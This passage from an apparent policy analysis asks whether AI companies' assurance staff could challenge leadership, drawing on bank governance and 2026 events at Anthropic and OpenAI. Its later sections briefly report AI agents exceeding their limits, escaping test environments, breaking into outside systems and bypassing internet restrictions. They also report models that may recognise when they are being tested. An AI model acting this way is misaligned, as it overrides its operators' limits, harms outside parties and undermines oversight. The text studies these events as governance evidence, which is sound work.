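Banks also get feedback that AI companies may not. A bad loan usually shows up in the accounts within a few years, and directors can then see that the CRO was right to object. If an AI company's test for biological-weapons risk is too easy, nothing may happen for a long time, or the first sign may be a catastrophe. An auditor who did not challenge the test could therefore look competent for years.

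The measures of success also differ. The bank studies measure share returns, profits and large losses, which matter to a bank's owners, but they don't measure harm to anyone else. If Stulz and colleagues are right that a good risk committee helps a bank take the risks it wants, a similar committee at an AI company might serve its shareholders well and still accept more risk than the public would.

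Similar studies of AI companies will also be hard to run. Aebi and colleagues studied up to 372 banks, whereas the Code's drafters expected no more than 15 providers of models with systemic risk. With so few, researchers could not separate the effect of a reporting line from other differences between companies. They will have to rely on individual cases and on what employees are willing to tell them.

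## Whether assurance staff in AI companies can challenge leadership

Since 2023, AI companies have had several public disputes about safety, and their leaders have sometimes stopped work because of such concerns. Few of these cases directly involve assurance staff. The people who spoke up were mostly directors, researchers or test teams. To judge a case, it helps to know who made the decision, who raised the concern, and whether that person was an operator (first line), a risk monitor or an assurance provider.

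### Who holds the assurance role

Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its scaling policy. In October 2024, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* announced that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, would take over from Sam McCandlish, the chief technology officer, both co-founders. Each held the post alongside his senior technical job, which an EU bank could not allow its head of internal audit to do. The Code came later, and its presumption list bars a larger company from giving even the monitoring role to an executive responsible for research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to keeping the post.

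One advantage of having a chief scientist oversee assurance is that he can stop a training run himself, whereas an auditor can only report on it. But he would struggle to give the board a detached opinion on research he helped direct.

Anthropic may assign the Code's assurance role in a document other than its scaling policy. The policy is voluntary, and version 3.4 (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026) leaves any legal requirements that go further to separate documents. The AI Office receives the company's full Framework under the Code, so it should be able to see who has the role.

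More is publicly known about who would receive the assurance. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock-market listing in late October 2026. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report. Neither is an AI researcher, so they would depend heavily on whoever explains the test results to them.

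At OpenAI, the main recipient is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that has controlled the company since its restructuring in October 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that the Foundation appoints every director and that the committee holds a veto. OpenAI's board also has an audit committee. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* reports that in July 2026 the company chose Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY Mellon, to chair it, with the aim of strengthening financial oversight.

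That same month, OpenAI's safety head, Johannes Heidecke, left and his department was placed under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions on models, products and launches. That is a good reason to put engineers who build safeguards next to researchers, but the arrangement is poor for anyone in the department who has to assess the research independently. OpenAI kept a separate head of preparedness, who deals with severe risks.

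| Post or body | Company | Place in the three lines model |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic | Second line, although the two holders named in 2024 also had senior technical jobs |
| Board safety and risk committee | Anthropic | Receives assurance |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Outside management; chooses most directors |
| Vice president of research and safety | OpenAI | First line, perhaps with second-line tasks |
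| Head of preparedness | OpenAI | Second line |
| Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI Foundation | Receives assurance |
| Board audit committee | OpenAI | Receives assurance, at least on finances |

The people in the table own risk, monitor it or oversee those who do. None of them has an internal audit role, where the main job would be to assure the board that the risk management process works. Either company may have given that job to someone less visible.

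Gomez and colleagues found in December 2025 that AI companies obtained security certificates and had outsiders test particular capabilities. They saw "little evidence" that assurance extended to governance, organisational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks. They describe internal audit as standard at listed companies, so listing on a stock market could lead an AI company to set up an audit team. But a team hired to check revenue and spending would not examine tests for biological-weapons risk unless the board told it to.

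### Who could protect an assurance lead

EU bank rules protect a head of audit by requiring the supervisory directors to approve her removal. Anthropic's best-known safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, instead gives trustees with no financial stake in the company the power to elect and remove most of its directors. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. An Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* (December 2023) that the Trust could not remove any employee.

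These limits concern who can dismiss staff, but an assurance lead needs someone who can prevent her dismissal. The board would have to provide that protection, for instance by resolving that only the directors may remove her. How well this worked would depend on how willing the directors were to oppose the chief executive.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share. These matters include the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. The Standard reports that the Trust's control of the board exempts Anthropic from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together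 can overrule the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

Having the Trust choose directors could protect an assurance lead quite well, but only if the board had first given itself a say in her dismissal. If the chief executive then wanted to dismiss her, directors chosen by the Trust could refuse, and they would have more reason to feel secure in their positions than directors elected by the founders. The founders might still try to change the Trust's powers, though doing so over one employee would be drastic and very visible.

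The Trust gained powers closer to assurance in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports and must approve the choice of reviewer, according to the policy's change log (Anthropic, 2026). Executives therefore can't choose a reviewer without the agreement of people who have no financial stake in the company. The same update entitles the Trust to regular briefings from the company. These are useful, but any that executives prepare don't give the Trust an independent source of information.

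The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI evidently accepted a director who would say this publicly, but he wrote the statement as he joined, before he could have taken part in any dispute there. A director's seat is also much safer than an employee's job. Christiano himself wants the world to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

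### Who raised the concern and who decided

The table applies the test to the main cases since 2023.

| Case | Who raised the concern | Who decided | Role of those who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, 2023 | Directors | Directors, but investors and staff forced a reversal | Recipients of assurance |
| Safety leaders leave OpenAI, 2024 | The leaders who left | Senior management | Operators or risk monitors |
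| Anthropic drops its pause pledge, 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic's leadership | Unclear |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause training, 2026 | Unclear, but the pauses followed incidents | Each company's leadership | Probably operators or risk monitors |
| OpenAI shelves a new model, 2026 | Apparently the staff who tested it | OpenAI's leadership | Probably operators or risk monitors |

No case clearly involves an assurance provider, so the evidence on whether one could challenge leadership is indirect. Each case relates to a different part of the question.

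OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than an auditor would. They had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, and they could dismiss the chief executive. They dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned after five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, and reports that two of the three directors who had dismissed him resigned. A rule that only directors may dismiss an auditor assumes that directors can resist a chief executive, which OpenAI's directors could not do.

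The crisis at OpenAI may also have made other boards more cautious. A Harvard Law paper described by Fortune argues that the directors harmed both investors and the mission they were supposed to protect, because Altman stayed while the directors and several leading researchers most concerned about safety left. The claim about the mission is harder to assess than the one about investors, because nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had not acted. But a director who accepts the argument might hesitate to confront a chief executive, even with a good audit report.

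The directors told the public they had lost confidence in Altman but gave staff and investors no documented finding to examine. An auditor's finding might have persuaded some staff and investors, or it might have made no difference to people whose shares were at stake.

In May 2024, two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, the chief executive, acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. Leike had led safety work rather than audited it, so he resembles a researcher or risk monitor who lost an argument about priorities. His resignation publicised the disagreement but removed a critic from the company, and he soon joined Anthropic.

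Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, spent the weekend of the OpenAI crisis assuring investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at his company. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic as it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there. The investors and clients wanted to hear that a small group of overseers could not suddenly remove the chief executive. Companies that depend on such investors will find it hard to promise them stability while giving internal critics real power.

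### When management can change the standard

Assurance staff need criteria to assess against. At an AI company, many of those criteria come from the company's own safety framework, which management can often change.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version of its scaling policy. The company had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

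Anthropic set the deadline, missed it, judged the consequences and then doubled the time allowed. It deserves credit for publishing these failures, and rushed tests can be worse than late ones. But an independent auditor could have asked whether more staff would have made the tests both thorough and on time, and reported to the directors before anyone changed the rule.

An outsider noticed another change to Anthropic's policy. In the 2023 version, Anthropic had promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. When the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that it had not fully kept this promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define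 capability thresholds for the fourth level, though the original promise had also covered early-warning tests. The main web page on the policy's history did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, but a document linked from it did.

The largest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's earlier policy had committed the company to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and to pausing if its safeguards were too weak. Version 3.0 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it would not promise to follow alone. Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development and the world could end up less safe.

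This is a serious argument, and many of Anthropic's employees may agree with it. Critics still felt misled. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The change shows that leadership could withdraw the company's most demanding safety promise before it had ever forced the company to stop, though it does not show that safety staff objected and were overruled.

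The new policy also makes an adverse finding easier to dispute. Under the old policy, an auditor who found the safeguards on a new model too weak could have told the directors that the company had to pause. Under the new one, she can tell them that the case in the Risk Report is weak, and executives can answer that the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but its leaders make that decision.

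However, the new policy gives a reviewer more information. The company must publish Risk Reports that explain its reasoning, and a roadmap of safety goals on which it grades itself. It also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by people or models. An assurance lead with the right to read those logs would no longer depend on an executive's account. Without that right, the logs would mainly help management monitor staff.

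For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic's policy recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from circumventing its rules on using those models. This comes close to the principle behind independent assurance, but it is a recommendation for the industry, so Anthropic does not promise to adopt it alone.

### What shares do to a challenge

OpenAI's staff held valuable shares in November 2023, which gave them a strong personal reason to want the crisis over Altman's dismissal to end quickly. They joined the campaign to bring him back, but nobody can say how much the shares influenced them. Many may have supported him for other reasons, such as loyalty or anger at the board's silence.

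A stock-market listing increases the money employees have at stake. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic sought a valuation of $2 trillion, compared with $965 billion in its previous private funding round. The Standard later put the expected figure at $1.5 trillion. Leaving aside newly issued shares, an employee's $1 million in shares at the private valuation would be worth between about $1.6 million and $2.1 million after the listing. An auditor with shares who found a serious flaw a month before such a listing would know that reporting it could reduce their value.

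Colleagues who own shares could hinder an auditor even if she has a fixed salary. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Employees with shares could lose a great deal of money because of her report, and she would need their help to obtain and understand records. An employee who resents her can answer questions slowly without openly refusing.

Anthropic's leaders have tried to reduce the influence of money. They have pledged to give 80% of their shares in the company to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. A founder with $10 billion in shares would keep $2 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost the founder $200 million and the chosen charities $800 million. Ordinary employees can also pledge shares, and Mowshowitz reports that their special voting rights depend almost entirely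 on how much they pledge. These arrangements do not make assurance staff's pay independent of the company's success.

The Trust's members come closest to the standard in bank rules because they have no financial interest in the company. An assurance lead could meet the same standard if she held no shares and were paid in cash. The job would appeal less to an employee who expects the share price to double, so the company might have to offer a much higher salary.

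### Controls that missed the incidents of 2026

From July 2026, leading AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their AI agents exceeded the limits set for them. In some, agents left test environments and broke into outside systems. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* describes several of the cases. The companies' containment and monitoring had failed, at least in part.

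These failures are weaker evidence about internal challenge than they may seem. If an engineer warned that a test environment was insecure and a manager told her to run the test anyway, the company had a problem with internal challenge. If nobody noticed the weakness, the company lacked expertise or a thorough review. A board would need different remedies for the two problems, because protecting an auditor's job does not help her find a flaw she is not looking for.

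Months earlier, Gomez and colleagues had written that the risks of using powerful models inside a company before release were mostly outside the scope of existing external assurance. An internal auditor could have filled this gap by checking, for example, whether anyone had tried to break out of the test environment before the agents did. The auditor might still have missed the weakness, since some agents exploited previously unknown flaws.

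In November, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it contains models during research, monitors those in internal use and protects against misuse after release. An assurance provider would examine these controls, and a company's own description of them cannot replace that examination, particularly when similar controls have recently failed.

### When tests are inconclusive

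Assurance staff can challenge leadership more easily when the evidence is clear. If a written limit allows five failures in 100 tests and the model fails 20, even a junior auditor can say that the model exceeded the limit. Many questions about the most capable models don't have such clear answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for AI that can do AI research. It acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk of sabotage. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic also wrote that models may realise when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

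The more a result depends on judgment, the more easily a confident executive can prevail. If an auditor says the evidence does not support a conclusion, the executive can answer that it does not support the opposite conclusion either. A written rule for deciding what the company does under such uncertainty could help, for instance by treating a threshold as reached unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

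Time and resources also limit what an auditor can prove. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that, according to Anthropic, new models could develop too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Hindustan Times reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. The figure doesn't show whether that was enough, but an auditor who wanted to repeat a test that needs a lot of computing power would probably have to compete with every other safety project for it.

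### Pauses and a shelved model

The best evidence that safety concerns can prevail comes from the second half of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent got round restrictions on internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training for several weeks.

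At the end of September, OpenAI decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after what the Los Angeles Times calls a poor showing in safety evaluations. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

These decisions were expensive, which suggests that AI companies sometimes listen to their safety staff even when money is at stake. Somebody ran tests that the model could fail and reported the failure to people with the power to act. Internal audit could achieve little in a company where these steps did not work.

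A leader's decision to act on a safety team's warning does not show that the team could have prevailed if the leader had disagreed. Suppose two companies each find that a new model exceeds its permissions. At the first, the chief executive is already worried and cancels the release. At the second, the chief executive wants to go ahead, but the assurance lead tells the directors that the tests that found the problem were sound, and they overrule him. The two companies' public announcements would be much the same, although only the second has shown that its assurance can prevail when the chief executive disagrees.

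By September, OpenAI's leaders had their own reasons to be careful. The company had already had public incidents, and another could have driven away customers and brought tougher regulation. Altman had also signalled that the company would not go ahead with its planned stock-market listing amid growing safety risks. He and the safety staff may well have wanted the same thing. A more revealing case would be a warning about a popular model after its launch date had been announced, with no recent accident to support the warning.

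Anthropic's legal form gives its leaders some room to accept a warning from assurance staff. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a wider public purpose, and it tells investors in its filing that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities as a result. This makes it easier for a willing leader to stop a release, but it does not give an assurance lead the power to require it.

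Published investigations are another sign of openness. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, published reports on the incident alongside OpenAI's own. The embedded evaluators who began work in the autumn may criticise a company before something goes wrong. But outsiders don't risk a job at the company they criticise, so their reports are better evidence that the companies will tolerate outside criticism than that an employee could safely make the same criticism to the board.

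### Disputes that leave no public trace

The public cases are an unrepresentative sample. If an assurance lead privately persuades a chief executive to delay a launch, neither has much reason to announce it, so successful challenges may be more common than they appear. Outsiders also won't hear about objections that staff drop because they fear for their jobs. The public learns about some of the failures through resignations and leaks, and about successes when leaders want credit for being careful and the company announces them.

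Anonymous reporting could reveal more disputes. Anthropic expanded its internal reporting channels in early 2026 and added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might breach the scaling policy. But an increase in reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more was going wrong or that employees were more willing to speak up.

Internal records would be much more informative. A company could count how often its assurance provider gave the directors an adverse opinion and how often executives disagreed with that opinion, and check what the directors then did. Earlier drafts of the provider's reports would show whether anyone had softened them. The dates of the reports would show whether the provider objected before the decision or only after an accident. Personnel records would show whether people who gave unwelcome opinions kept their jobs.

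Even a few such cases would help show whether assurance staff can challenge leadership. If directors had twice backed an assurance lead against a chief executive who wanted to launch, and the lead still had her job a year later, that would be better evidence than any number of voluntary pauses. A record with no adverse opinions would be ambiguous, because the company might be unusually careful or the assurance lead might not be voicing objections. The AI Office could start by asking Signatories for the records of key decisions that they keep under Measure 10.1 of the Code.
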